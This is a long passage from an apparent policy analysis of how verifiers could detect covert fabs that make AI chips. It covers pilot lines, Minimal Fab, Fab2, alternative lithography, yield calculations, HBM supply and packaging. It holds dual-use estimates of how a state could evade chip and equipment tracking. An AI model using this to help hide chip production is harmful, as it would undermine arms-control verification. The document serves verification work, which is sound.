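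The 2,000-square-metre extension is as large as the cleanroom estimated earlier for a line of a hundred tools, but it adds to a working line rather than housing a complete one. imec is linking its cleanrooms with automated storage so that wafers can move between them. Even this addition is expensive. According to the European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026), the total investment is €2.5 billion. The EU is paying €700 million, national and regional governments another €700 million, and ASML and other companies the rest.

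Imec says the new tools will speed up its learning cycles. A research centre buys equipment for variety and speed, so its size is a poor guide to the smallest line that could make one fixed product. At 20 square metres per tool, 12,000 square metres would hold 600 tools, several times as many as a single process needs.

Albany is stronger evidence for small lines, though less information about it is public. IBM developed its 2 nm process there and announced it in 2021 with a test chip. According to heise, IBM no longer operates its own chip factories. A company can therefore develop an advanced process as far as a working test chip without a commercial fab, though IBM still relies on other companies to make its products.

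The table sets the three lines side by side. A dash marks a gap in the public figures discussed here.

| | Rapidus, Chitose | imec, Leuven | Albany NanoTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom | — | Over 12,000 m² | — |
| Tools | Over 200 (June 2025) | — | — |
| EUV scanners | At least 1 | — | — |
| Wafer starts per month | — (plan for 2027: about 6,000) | — | — |
| Staff | — (over 150 engineers sent to Albany) | — | — |
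| Cost | About ¥2.6 trillion for 2 nm research, including future years | €2.5 billion for NanoIC alone | — |
| Groundbreaking to first transistors | 22 months | — | — |
| Working transistor | Yes, July 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Working test chip or memory | Apparently not by November 2026 | Yes, SRAM test cells | Yes, 2 nm test chip in 2021 |
| Large processor at usable yield | No | None known | None known |

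None of the three gives both its cleanroom area and its number of tools, so the assumption of 20 square metres per tool remains untested. More importantly, no line in the table is known to have made large processors at a usable yield (last row). The companies that do so at 2 nm are commercial manufacturers such as TSMC, which Tom's Hardware says began volume production in late 2025.

This is weak evidence that small lines can't make AI processors. Research centres have little reason to try, since their partners have large fabs for that purpose. Of the three, only Rapidus is trying to turn a pilot line into a source of products, and it has not finished. But a verifier also can't conclude from a pilot line that a fab of that size would work as a secret source of AI chips, because the evidence supports only the claim that a small line can make transistors and test chips.

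### What the lines borrow

IBM developed the process Rapidus uses and announced it more than two years before Rapidus broke ground. The two companies signed a partnership in December 2022. According to Tom's Hardware, Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany in 2023 and 2024 to learn the process on IBM's line. About 80 of them later returned to Chitose to transfer it and adjust it for production. The 22 months from groundbreaking to transistors therefore include building the fab and transferring an existing process, but not the years IBM spent developing it.

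Under METI's plan, imec also helps Rapidus with EUV patterning, and the subcontractors include Dai Nippon Printing, which makes photomasks, and J.E.T., which makes wafer-cleaning equipment. Rapidus (2026) describes an analysis centre next to the main fab, where staff examine the structure and chemistry of samples and test how long circuits last. Rapidus's packaging research has a cleanroom of about 9,000 square metres in a neighbouring Seiko Epson plant, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus unveils plans for new R&D facility and clean room*. A violator could package a few thousand chips in much less space, but a count of the tools in the main fab would miss the analysis and packaging equipment.

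Outsiders work inside imec's line. In European Interest's *EU launched NanoIC, its largest Chips Act pilot line*, imec's chief executive, Luc Van den hove, says that chipmakers, equipment firms and materials suppliers work side by side with its researchers. When a new resist or etching gas causes problems, people from the company that makes it may be in the same building. ASML has also agreed to install its whole product range in Leuven.

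High-NA EUV is a newer version of EUV whose optics collect light over a wider angle and so print finer patterns. Before imec had a high-NA scanner in Leuven, Belgium, it shared a laboratory with ASML in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, where chipmakers could use a prototype scanner and the tools around it. ASML was due to deliver imec's own machine in March 2026.

### A line in isolation

A violator could not count on most of this help. If a line like Rapidus's lost all its partners, it would keep its building, its installed tools and what its engineers had learned. It would lose its supply of spare parts and outside masks, and it would have to solve its process problems alone. The loss of masks might hurt quickly, because stockpiled masks help only with a design that already works, and engineers who change a circuit to fix a fault need new ones.

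Rapidus may be a mild test of what happens when a chipmaker gets less outside help. Chiang reports in *Rapidus scales back US 2nm R&D early, raising timeline and funding concerns* that the company began cutting back its US research ahead of schedule because of limited funds and time pressure. It missed the SRAM milestone that summer. No public evidence connects the two events, and the memory might have been late anyway. But Rapidus had already completed much of the transfer from Albany, and its engineers apparently still had a great deal to solve.

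An isolated state with no advanced chip industry would probably need many years to build a useful covert fab. It would have to repeat both the work IBM did before 2021 and the work Rapidus has done since, without help from IBM's engineers. Stolen documents could shorten this, but probably not by much, since even Rapidus, which had a licence and a willing partner, sent more than 150 people to learn the process in person.

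A state that already has an advanced fab, by contrast, has its own equivalent of Albany. Its engineers could transfer a process they know to a second site without asking a foreign company for help. If the second site had the same models of tools, they might not need to change the process much, and they could start from a design kit and a processor design that already work. The transfer from Albany to Chitose suggests that this could take fewer than a hundred experienced people. The staff and process records of declared fabs therefore matter to a verifier, as well as their output. If several dozen process engineers left a declared fab for no clear reason, a verifier would have good reason to ask why.

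Such a state would still need equipment and materials. SMIC makes chips without EUV, but in large, known fabs with foreign immersion scanners. This is only weak evidence that a small line could operate without any foreign tools, parts or expertise.

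## Minimal Fab and other small-footprint designs

The pilot lines in Chitose, Leuven and Albany process the same 300 mm wafers as commercial fabs, so they need the same large tools. A fab for much smaller wafers could use much smaller tools. Shiro Hara, an engineer at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), came up with a cheap fab of this kind that would work outside a cleanroom, and in 2004 AIST gave him ¥300 million to develop it, according to his interview with Nanoindustry. He called the result Minimal Fab, and companies can now buy it.

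### How Minimal Fab works

The wafer is a disc 12.5 mm across, about the size of a shirt button, cut by laser from a standard-size wafer. A 300 mm wafer has 576 times the area.

Every tool fits in a cabinet of the same size. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) gives its dimensions as 294 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 1,440 mm high. Each cabinet takes up 0.13 square metres of floor, so a hundred would cover 13 square metres, excluding walking space between them. The earlier estimate for a hundred full-sized tools was 2,000 square metres.

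Minimal Fab has no cleanroom because the wafer never touches the air in the room. The wafer travels in a small sealed container, which a person or a robot docks to the next tool. *Analyses on Cleanroom-Free Performance and Transistor Manufacturing Cycle Time of Minimal Fab* (Khumpuang, Imura and Hara, 2015) explains that the wafer passes through an airtight port into a clean chamber, where the tool processes it. Large fabs also move wafers in sealed pods, but they keep their tools in a cleanroom.

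Minimal Fab prints its patterns without photomasks. Frost & Sullivan's *minimal fab technology* describes an exposure tool that works like a digital cinema projector, shining light onto an array of tiny mirrors that form the pattern. An engineer changes the circuit by editing a file. An isolated line would therefore not need photomasks, which would otherwise be one of its most important supplies.

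The tools also need few services. Nanoindustry lists electricity, air, nitrogen and exhaust ventilation, and says that washing a wafer takes only half a cubic centimetre of liquid.

Hara and colleagues aimed for a fab that would cost a thousandth as much as a large one. SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million, compared with up to $10 billion for one of TSMC's largest fabs. The Japanese manufacturer JTEKT says that for an order of 10,000 chips, Minimal Fab cuts the cost per unit of chip area to about an eighth and the delivery time from 1–6 months to 1–3 days. That speed would greatly help engineers trying to fix a process, but much of it comes from making simple circuits that need far fewer steps than an AI chip.

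### What it has made

The best-documented product is a test chip for spacecraft. JAXA (2019), the Japanese space agency, designed a circuit of about 1,000 transistors and showed that it worked. The circuit was a four-bit shift register, which passes four bits along a chain, with input and output connections. It had two layers of aluminium wiring. For comparison, Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors.

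Progress since then has been modest. *Fabrication of minimal Open PDK and Application to OPamp* reports that by 2024 the developers had verified a circuit of about 1,000 logic gates. A gate usually contains a few transistors, so this circuit probably had several thousand. The paper describes Minimal Fab as still at the prototyping stage and outlines a plan to build a process design kit for it. *Study of Device Process Using Minimal Fab Ion Implantation Tool (II)* reports practical yields for logic circuits and amplifiers made entirely with Minimal Fab tools.

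Some earlier chips were made partly in conventional fabs. Frost & Sullivan note that Minimal Fab's developers sometimes send wafers to a conventional fab to have films deposited, because their own deposition tools lag behind the rest. *Fabrication and Characterization of SOI-CMOS Using Minimal-Fab and Mega-Fab Hybrid Process* (Liu, Tanaka and colleagues, 2018) describes circuits made on the small wafers using both kinds of fab.

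Public evidence suggests that the finest feature Minimal Fab can print today is between half a micrometre and a few micrometres, though the exact figure is hard to establish. AIST slides from 2011 describe a coat of photoresist about one micrometre thick. A line of resist much taller than it is wide tends to fall over, so that coat would suit lines of about half a micrometre (500 nm) or more. The developers may use thinner coats now, but Miura and colleagues still describe problems typical of large transistors. They add dopants by coating the silicon with a liquid source and heating it, but the heat also spreads the dopants sideways under the gate, which makes the transistor's channel shorter than intended. They also have trouble aligning the gate with the regions on either side of it.

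They propose building the gate first and then using an ion implanter, so that the gate shields the channel from the dopants. Mainstream chipmakers made that change in the 1970s.

Yokogawa, which sells Minimal Fab, recommends it in *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* for prototypes, small runs of many different products, and training engineers and students. It does not market Minimal Fab as a route to advanced processors. The Japanese government also seems to want the technology for training. According to Shen's *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent*, the government has revived the half-inch technology because the country is short of chip engineers.

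### Could it make an AI chip?

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 mm². A Minimal Fab wafer has an area of 123 mm², but resist does not coat its edge evenly, and Hara's *Ultra-Small Semiconductor Industrial System* puts the useful area at about 100 mm². The largest square that fits in a circle of that area is about 8 mm on a side, or 64 mm². Even if Minimal Fab could match the H100's density, its owner would have to split the processor into 13 pieces, make each on its own wafer, and join them with very good packaging.

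This is awkward but not absurd, because chip companies already join several dies into one processor. The amount of silicon is not the main obstacle either. Hara told Nanoindustry that Minimal Fab can process about 10,000 wafers a week, which have the same area as about 17 standard wafers. A week has 10,080 minutes, so he seems to assume that a line finishes one wafer a minute around the clock. A line running an advanced process would be much slower. In the fab that Hassoun and colleagues simulated, a wafer goes through 632 steps on 105 types of tool, or about six visits to each type. At a minute per visit, a line with one of each tool could finish about 1,700 small wafers a week. These have the area of only about three standard wafers, but they would be enough for about 130 processors of 13 pieces each.

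Minimal Fab can't make AI chips because its features are too large. The finest lines in a 7 nm-class chip are about 20 nm wide. If Minimal Fab prints 500 nm lines, which may be generous, each transistor is 25 times as long and as wide, and takes up 625 times the area. The H100's circuit would then cover half a square metre of silicon, or the useful area of about 5,000 small wafers. Even at Hara's 10,000 wafers a week, the line could make the parts for only two such processors, and nobody could get 5,000 pieces to work together as one fast chip. Advanced processors also need a dozen or more layers of wiring, whereas the JAXA chip had two.

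A verifier therefore has no reason to worry about a Minimal Fab line as it exists today, but its size and price show how much equipment shrinks when the wafer does. InchFab, an American company, has taken a similar approach with self-contained tools for etching silicon and depositing films. It now sells complete small fabs to start-ups, universities and companies with low or medium volumes, according to ISES's *InchFab*. In 2020 it presented results from a tool that etches silicon at about 6 micrometres a minute. That rate is useful for making sensors and tiny mechanical parts, but it doesn't show whether the tools could make a modern transistor, whose parts are hundreds of times smaller than 6 micrometres.

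### Fab2

Fab2 is the most ambitious company in this area. It wants to mass-produce small fabs, according to *Jim Keller startup Fab2 targets small-fab mass production* (Chang, 2026). Jim Keller, a well-known chip designer, and Sam Zeloof, who made chips in his parents' garage as a teenager, founded the company as Atomic Semi. It took its new name in 2026 and moved its headquarters from California to Austin, Texas.

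*Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Fab2 designs all of its own equipment, from pumps and valves to lithography. It assembles the parts into tools and the tools into fabs. The fabs would work on pieces of silicon far smaller than a standard wafer and produce a prototype within hours. Tracking chipmaking equipment relies on the assumption that anyone who wants a fab has to buy from a few well-known suppliers, which Fab2 would undermine if it succeeded with an advanced process.

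A Crunchbase News article of 14 October 2026, reproduced on Simplify's *Fab2* page, reports that Fab2 raised $500 million at a valuation of $3.7 billion. A second article on the same page gives the same figures and says Fab2 announced the round on 8 September, but the two articles name different lead investors. Fab2 reportedly raised $15 million in its previous round, in 2023. At the $5 million average assumed earlier, the new funding would buy about a hundred full-sized tools.

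Fab2 has shown much less than these sums might suggest. Tom's Hardware reports that Zeloof got down to features of roughly 300 nm in his garage, before the company existed. Those features are about 15 times too coarse for a 7 nm-class chip. Simplify notes that as of September 2026, Fab2 had not disclosed any revenue, yields, customer volumes or deliveries of fabs.

Even the size of Fab2's premises is in doubt. Its website claims a 120,000-square-foot site (about 11,000 square metres) in Austin and a 30,000-square-foot site in nearby Lockhart. The *Austin American-Statesman* found no state record of the larger site, and the director of Lockhart's economic development corporation said that Fab2 had no plant there and had never dealt with the corporation, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點*. The newspaper did find plans to convert part of a warehouse in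 two phases, totalling about 13,600 square feet. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists the first phase as a $1.5 million conversion of 6,000 square feet of offices into research space. Fab2 may have leased other buildings that it has not yet altered, but its website is not reliable evidence of a factory in Lockhart.

### Why an electron beam is slow

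Tom's Hardware identifies speed as the main limit on Fab2's method, electron-beam lithography. The beam draws the pattern bit by bit, whereas an EUV scanner exposes a whole die in a fraction of a second. But the beam can draw very fine lines in the resist without a mask, and the equipment is far simpler than an EUV scanner.

The time to write one layer, leaving out pauses to move and align the wafer, is

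*t* = *D* × *A* / *I*

Here *D* is the dose, the electric charge that the resist needs per square centimetre, *A* is the area the beam has to expose, and *I* is the beam current. A typical dose is around 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. If the pattern covers half of an H100-sized die, *A* is about 4 square centimetres and the layer needs about 400 microcoulombs. The table gives the writing time at different currents, assuming 20 fine layers, ordinary lithography for the other layers, and 80% uptime.

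| Total beam current | One layer of one die | 20 layers of one die | Dies per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanoampere | 4.7 days | 94 days | 0.26 |
| 10 nanoamperes | 11 hours | 9.4 days | 2.6 |
| 100 nanoamperes | 68 minutes | 23 hours | 26 |
| 1 microampere | 7 minutes | 2.3 hours | 260 |

A 300 mm wafer holds roughly 60 dies of this size. At 10 nanoamperes, writing one wafer's 20 layers non-stop would take more than a year and a half. An EUV scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour prints one layer on all 60 dies in 18 seconds.

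A stronger beam writes faster but blurs the pattern, because electrons repel one another and widen the beam. Finer features also need a higher dose, because electrons land at random. At 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, about 2,500 electrons hit a square 20 nm on a side, and the number varies by about 2% between squares. A 10 nm square receives only about 620, and the variation doubles to 4%. Bringing it back to 2% requires four times the dose, which takes four times as long to write at the same beam current. Finer lines also require a weaker beam to limit the blur, which slows writing further.

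A machine can escape part of this trade-off by using many weak beams at once. Photomask makers already have writers with hundreds of thousands of beams, which could realistically carry a total current of about one microampere. These writers draw masks at four times the size of the finished circuit, so they may not be precise enough to write 20 nm lines directly on a wafer. If one could be adapted to do so, the last row of the table suggests that it could print about 260 large dies a month. That output would be too small to be useful to a chip company, but even if only one die in ten worked, it would yield about 80 processors in three months. Running 80 H100s for a year would reach the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

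Verifiers should therefore track multi-beam writers, even though the chip industry thinks of them as mask-making tools. A single-beam laboratory instrument matters much less, because even at 100 nanoamperes it could print only 26 dies a month, and few of them would be likely to work.

### Stamps and X-rays

Nanoimprint lithography uses the slow electron beam only once, to write the pattern on a stamp. A machine then presses the stamp into liquid resist on the wafer, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the stamp away. The stamp determines how fine the lines are, so the machine needs neither an EUV light source nor an elaborate lens.

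Canon launched a nanoimprint machine for chipmaking in 2023 and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas the following year. Canon says the machine can print lines 14 nm wide, which is in principle fine enough for a 7 nm-class chip. A small production line would also wear its stamps slowly. At 100 wafers a month and 60 dies per wafer, each layer needs only 6,000 impressions a month.

Nanoimprint is prone to defects because the stamp touches the wafer. A particle caught between them spoils an area much larger than itself, and if it scratches the stamp, every later die has the same flaw. The machine also has to align each layer to within a few nanometres while pressing on the wafer. The memory maker Kioxia has tested the method for years. Memory is a sensible place to start because its spare cells can make up for some of the flaws, while a processor's logic has few spares. Nanoimprint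 is a plausible substitute for a scanner in a small line, but defects would probably ruin a large share of the dies.

X-ray lithography is more speculative. X-rays have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, so in principle they can print finer patterns in a single exposure. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, announced in October 2025 that it had built an X-ray tool to rival ASML's best machines, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Startup Substrate Unveils X-Ray Lithography to Rival ASML* (2025). A particle accelerator produces the X-rays. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* reports that the company aims for the resolution of a 2 nm-class process at a tenth of the cost of EUV.

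The public evidence for this is thin. Substrate says it has demonstrated the tool at US national laboratories, and it has released images of fine patterns, which Reuters could not verify, according to Particle's *Substrate Touts X-Ray Lithography Breakthrough After $100 Million Raise*. In *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, TechInsights analyst Hutcheson (2025) pointed out that a company with no product for sale was promising to unseat both ASML and TSMC. Even good images of fine lines would be only a first step, since Rapidus already has a working EUV scanner and still struggled to make memory.

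A cheaper scanner would not necessarily be smaller, since an accelerator needs room and radiation shielding. SemiAnalysis' *how to kill 2 monopolies with 1 tool* puts the price of an EUV machine at $225 million. A tool at a tenth of that price would save a small line about $200 million, but the owner would still have to find about a hundred other tools.

The bigger effect would be on supply. Today a verifier can ask ASML where its EUV machines are. If Substrate, Canon or a state laboratory could achieve the same resolution by another method, ASML's records would no longer cover every machine capable of it. According to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*, Substrate plans to run its tool in its own fabs, so there might be no sales record to check.

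### What would have to change

To make AI chips, a fab like Minimal Fab would first need lithography about 25 times finer than the 500 nm assumed here, with each layer aligned to within a few nanometres. Electron beams and stamps can already make lines that fine, so this may be the easier part.

The rest of the line would be harder. AIST's early slides show roughly 15 kinds of tool, including furnaces, etchers, a coater and a sputtering machine for metal films. An advanced process needs more than 100, and many of them have to control films only a few atoms thick. Equipment makers have spent decades developing these tools for 300 mm wafers, and nobody sells a full set for wafers the size of a button. The builder of a miniature fab would have to redesign nearly all of them and then develop a new process to run on them. A small wafer is easier to heat or coat evenly than a large one, but each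 transistor still needs the same precision.

A violator in a hurry would probably not choose a miniature fab. A state that can get 300 mm tools, even old ones, could start from a process that already works, and a minimal line of such tools would fit in a small factory. Miniature fabs would become attractive mainly if tracking made standard tools very hard to divert, or if companies such as Fab2 did the development work first and sold the result. In the second case there should be some warning. Fab2 would have to show transistors with features of around 20 nm, then working memory arrays, and then large dies, and a company that has raised $500 million has strong reasons to publicise each of these, unlike a state laboratory doing the same work.

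## How many finished AI chips a small line delivers

A minimal line of full-sized tools could process up to several hundred wafers a month. The number of AI chips it delivers depends on how many dies fit on each wafer, how many of them work, and whether the owner can get memory and packaging for the working ones. The share that works varies the most. For a processor as large as the H100's, it can be more than a thousand times higher on a mature process than on a new one.

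### From wafers to working dies

Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some silicon at the edge goes to waste. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

*d* = π*s*² / (4*A*) − π*s* / √(2*A*)

Here *s* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the H100's 814 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies.

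The simplest formula for yield assumes that fatal flaws land at random. A die of area *A* then has an average of *D* × *A* flaws, where *D* is the defect density, and the chance that it has none is

*y* = exp(−*D* × *A*)

This is the Poisson yield formula. The table applies it to the H100's die, which measures 8.14 square centimetres.

| Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies a year at 1,000 wafers a month | At 100 wafers a month |
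|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 335,000 | 33,500 |
| 0.3 | 8.7% | 66,000 | 6,600 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 13,000 | 1,300 |
| 1.0 | 0.03% | 220 | 22 |

TSMC has reported about 0.1 defects per square centimeter for its mature 7 nm and 5 nm processes. A line that starts a tenth as many wafers delivers a tenth as many working dies, but one with five times the defect density delivers only about a twenty-sixth as many. A verifier therefore can't estimate a fab's output well from its size without also having some idea of its defect density.

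The Poisson formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies because real flaws tend to cluster, so a few dies collect many of them and more dies have none. A common correction replaces the formula with (1 + *DA*/α)^−α, where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the estimated yield at 0.5 defects per square centimetre rises from 1.7% to 11%, and a line that starts 100 wafers a month would deliver about 8,200 good dies a year.

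### Getting more from a bad process

Chip companies usually accept a die with some defects, because an AI processor contains many copies of the same computing core and the manufacturer can switch off the faulty ones. The H100's die has 144 cores, and Nvidia enables 132 of them in the main version, so up to 12 can be faulty.

This raises yield a great deal when defects are common. If we assume the cores cover 60% of the die, the other 40%, or 3.26 square centimetres, must still be free of defects. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the cores of an average die contain about two and a half defects, well within the allowance. Yield then depends almost entirely on the area outside the cores, and it rises from 1.7% to about 20%.

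Another option is to make smaller dies, test them, and join the good ones. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, list yield among the reasons the industry is moving this way. A 300 mm wafer holds about 300 dies a quarter the size of the H100's. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 36% of them are good, which is enough for 27 sets of four, whereas the same wafer would hold only one good H100-sized die. Testing the small dies before joining them is essential, because the chance that four untested dies all work is 36% to the fourth power, or 1.7%, the same as the yield of the large die.

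The table shows how many processors a line that starts 100 wafers a month could make in a year by each method. The figures don't account for losses when joining the dies.

| Defects per cm² | One flawless large die | One large die with 12 spare cores | Four small dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33,500 | 54,600 | 73,400 |
| 0.3 | 6,600 | 28,500 | 48,900 |
| 0.5 | 1,300 | 14,800 | 32,500 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 2,900 | 11,800 |

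A line with one defect per square centimetre would make almost no flawless large dies, but it could still make thousands of processors a year by joining small ones. Joined dies perform worse than a single die of the same total area, because each needs space for the circuits that connect it to its neighbours, and moving data between dies takes more time and energy than moving it within one.

Huawei seems to have made this trade. According to Epoch AI, its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 mm² each, while its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, joins two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei likely switched to smaller dies to improve yield, since it had relied on TSMC for many of the larger ones and now depends mostly on SMIC. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* describes plans for a chip that joins four dies.

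The owner could also choose an older process. Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 have dies of nearly the same size, made on 12 nm, 7 nm and 5 nm-class processes. Nvidia rates them at 125, 312 and 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the V100 has about an eighth of the H100's speed and the A100 about a third. Some of the improvement came from better designs, so a modern design made on an older process might narrow the gap.

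An older process with few defects can deliver more total computing power than a newer one with many. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the older process would produce 33,500 flawless V100-sized dies from 1,200 wafers, equivalent to about 4,200 H100s. With 0.5, the newer process would produce 1,300 flawless A100-sized dies from the same number of wafers, equivalent to about 400 H100s. The V100-sized chips would need roughly twice as much electricity as the A100-sized ones for the same work.

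### What Chinese fabs achieve

Published estimates of the yield of Huawei's AI chips range from 20% to 40%. Asia Financial's *Four of five Huawei AI chips defective as US sanctions bite* cites a 2024 TrendForce estimate that SMIC's yield was 20% for the Ascend 910B after more than six months of production. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* cites an early 2025 *Financial Times* figure of nearly 40% for the 910C, with a target of 60%. Analysts at Mizuho estimated about 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Morgan Stanley expected 30% by the end of 2025, with SMIC making 7,000 wafers a month, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

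For a 665 mm² die, yields of 20% to 40% imply 0.24 to 0.14 defects per square centimetre. This is close to the good end of the tables, but there are reasons to doubt it. If Huawei sells chips with some cores switched off, as is normal, the true defect density is higher. It is also unclear how many of these dies SMIC made. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C, and McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910B and 910C chips.

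Morgan Stanley's figures are also hard to reconcile with Huawei's plans. A wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, so 7,000 wafers a month at a 30% yield would produce about 2 million good dies a year. Huawei planned to make up to 1 million in 2025, according to Gulf News. SMIC may have reached that wafer rate only late in the year, or the true yield may have been lower. Estimates of finished chips for 2025 differ by a factor of four, from the 200,000 that McGuire attributes to the US Department of Commerce to the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis gives, even though the company is well known and its fabs are visible from the street.

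Yields are probably lower on SMIC's more advanced processes. Fedasiuk and Torres report that its 5 nm-class process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* cites one analyst's figure of a 20% yield at 3,000 wafers a month. A 20% yield on dies the size of a phone processor, about 137 mm², would imply about 1.2 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, a line with 100 wafer starts a month would produce about five flawless H100-sized dies a year.

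SMIC's latest process, N+3, has similar problems. A TechInsights analyst expects significant yield trouble because N+3 prints its fine wiring by multi-patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) finds that N+3 reaches only the density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. A violator without EUV would probably do better with an ordinary 7 nm process than with the densest one it could manage.

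At 100 wafers a month and a 30% yield, a small line would make about 28,800 good dies a year, enough for 14,400 processors like the 910C. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of such processors survive packaging, which would leave about 11,500. McGuire reports that DeepSeek researchers found the 910C to be 60% as good as an H100, so the year's output would equal about 6,900 H100s.

### Why a small line improves slowly

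The estimate of 6,900 H100-equivalents is based on a small line matching SMIC's yield, but SMIC has processed far more wafers. It processes 7,000 a month, which would take the small line almost six years.

Engineers raise yield by changing one step on some wafers and comparing the results. Suppose a change would cut the defect density from 0.5 to 0.4 per square centimetre. The average wafer would then have 2.4 good H100-sized dies instead of 1.1. Chance variation between wafers is large compared with this difference, so engineers would need about 15 wafers with the change and 15 without it to detect the improvement reliably. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month starts 30 in about an hour. A line that starts 100 a month needs nine days, and one that starts a wafer a day needs a month. Engineers may have dozens of changes to test, and they learn the result of each only when the wafers reach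 the end of the line, often months later.

Having one tool of each type makes faults harder to trace. When a batch of wafers fails in a large fab, engineers check which machines processed it. If the bad wafers all went through the same etcher and the good ones went through others, that etcher is probably the cause. In the smallest line, every wafer goes through the same etcher, so engineers can't make this comparison.

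Idle tools can also cause defects. Films build up on the walls of an etching or deposition chamber and change while the chamber is idle, so the first wafers after a pause may come out differently. Fabs run dummy wafers first to prevent this, and a line that starts one real wafer a day might need several dummies for each one.

A small line does have some advantages. Large fabs inspect only a sample of their wafers at each stage because measuring takes time. On a small line the measuring tools would otherwise be idle, so staff could inspect every wafer after every important step. They could count visible flaws without waiting for finished chips, and use small test circuits to find many of the others. They could also use wafers for experiments without keeping customers waiting.

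A hidden line would benefit most from a process transferred from a declared fab. Under its Copy Exactly policy, Intel reproduced the equipment and settings of its development fab in its production fabs so that they would start with similar yields. A hidden line that copied a good fab this way might start near 0.2 defects per square centimetre, while one whose owner was developing a new process could easily stay above 0.5 for years.

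### High-bandwidth memory

The 910C has eight HBM stacks, so a year's output of 14,400 processors would need about 115,000.

To make a stack, a memory fab first produces wafers of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of computers. Other machines etch holes through each die, fill them with copper to carry signals between layers, and grind the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre. Another machine stacks eight or more dies on a base die and bonds them. If each of eight bonds works 99% of the time, 92% of the stacks are good, but if each works 95% of the time, only 66% are.

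A DRAM wafer holds roughly 580 HBM dies of about 110 mm² each. If half of them went into working eight-layer stacks, each wafer would provide 36 stacks, and the violator would need to start about 265 memory wafers a month. If only 15% did, which is plausible for a beginner, the violator would need almost 900 wafers a month. The hidden memory line would therefore need to process several times as many wafers as the processor line it served.

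The memory line would need roughly another hundred tools, since DRAM is made with the same basic operations as logic chips. A violator might run both processes on some of the same tools, because most of them would sit idle part of the time. But DRAM stores each bit in a tall, narrow capacitor that logic chips don't have, so the violator would have to develop a second difficult process and buy special etching and deposition tools.

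The stacking line could be much smaller. To make 115,000 stacks a year, it has to place about 920,000 dies. One or two bonding machines could do this if each die takes half a minute and the machines run 80% of the time. The line also needs machines for etching the holes, plating, thinning, cutting and testing. With one of each, a line of 10 to 20 machines might be enough, though this is a guess. The line doesn't have to be next to the memory fab. SemiAnalysis reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT relies partly on separate packaging companies for this work, whereas Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron do it themselves.

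The process of making HBM is harder to master than the machines. CXMT can process over 250,000 DRAM wafers a month, yet SemiAnalysis expected it to make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. A violator with no DRAM experience would be very unlikely to succeed in making HBM secretly on a line a thousandth the size.

Using HBM stockpiled before the agreement would be easier. According to SemiAnalysis, China acquired 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung supplied in the month between the announcement and enforcement of US export controls on HBM. One per cent of that stockpile would supply the 100-wafer line for more than a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026, but another state could build a similar stockpile before an agreement took effect.

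An agreement should therefore count HBM stacks as well as AI chips, and it should start early. Only a few companies make HBM, so their sales records would be a good place to begin, but they wouldn't be enough. SemiAnalysis reports that distributors supplied Chinese buyers with non-functional chips that had working HBM attached. An inspector who counted only working processors would have missed that memory.

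### The packaging plant

A packaging plant joins HBM to a processor by mounting both on an interposer, usually a plain slice of silicon that carries thousands of fine wires between them. It then attaches the interposer to a larger base, connects power and signals, and tests the result.

An interposer has no transistors, and its wires are coarse compared with those of an advanced chip. If each interposer measures about 1,700 mm², a wafer holds 25, so 14,400 processors a year would need about 50 interposer wafers a month. The processor line could probably make these itself. An assembly machine would then have to place two processor dies and eight memory stacks on each interposer, or 144,000 pieces a year. At a minute each, one machine could do this in about 2,400 hours. The smallest packaging plant would therefore have one of each type of machine, perhaps another 10 to 20 in total. At 20 square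 metres per machine, the plant would fit in 200 to 400 square metres.

A single packaging mistake can waste ten good parts. If each placement succeeds 98% of the time, about 82% of the packages work, close to the 80% that Epoch AI assumes. If each placement succeeds 90% of the time, only 35% of the packages work.

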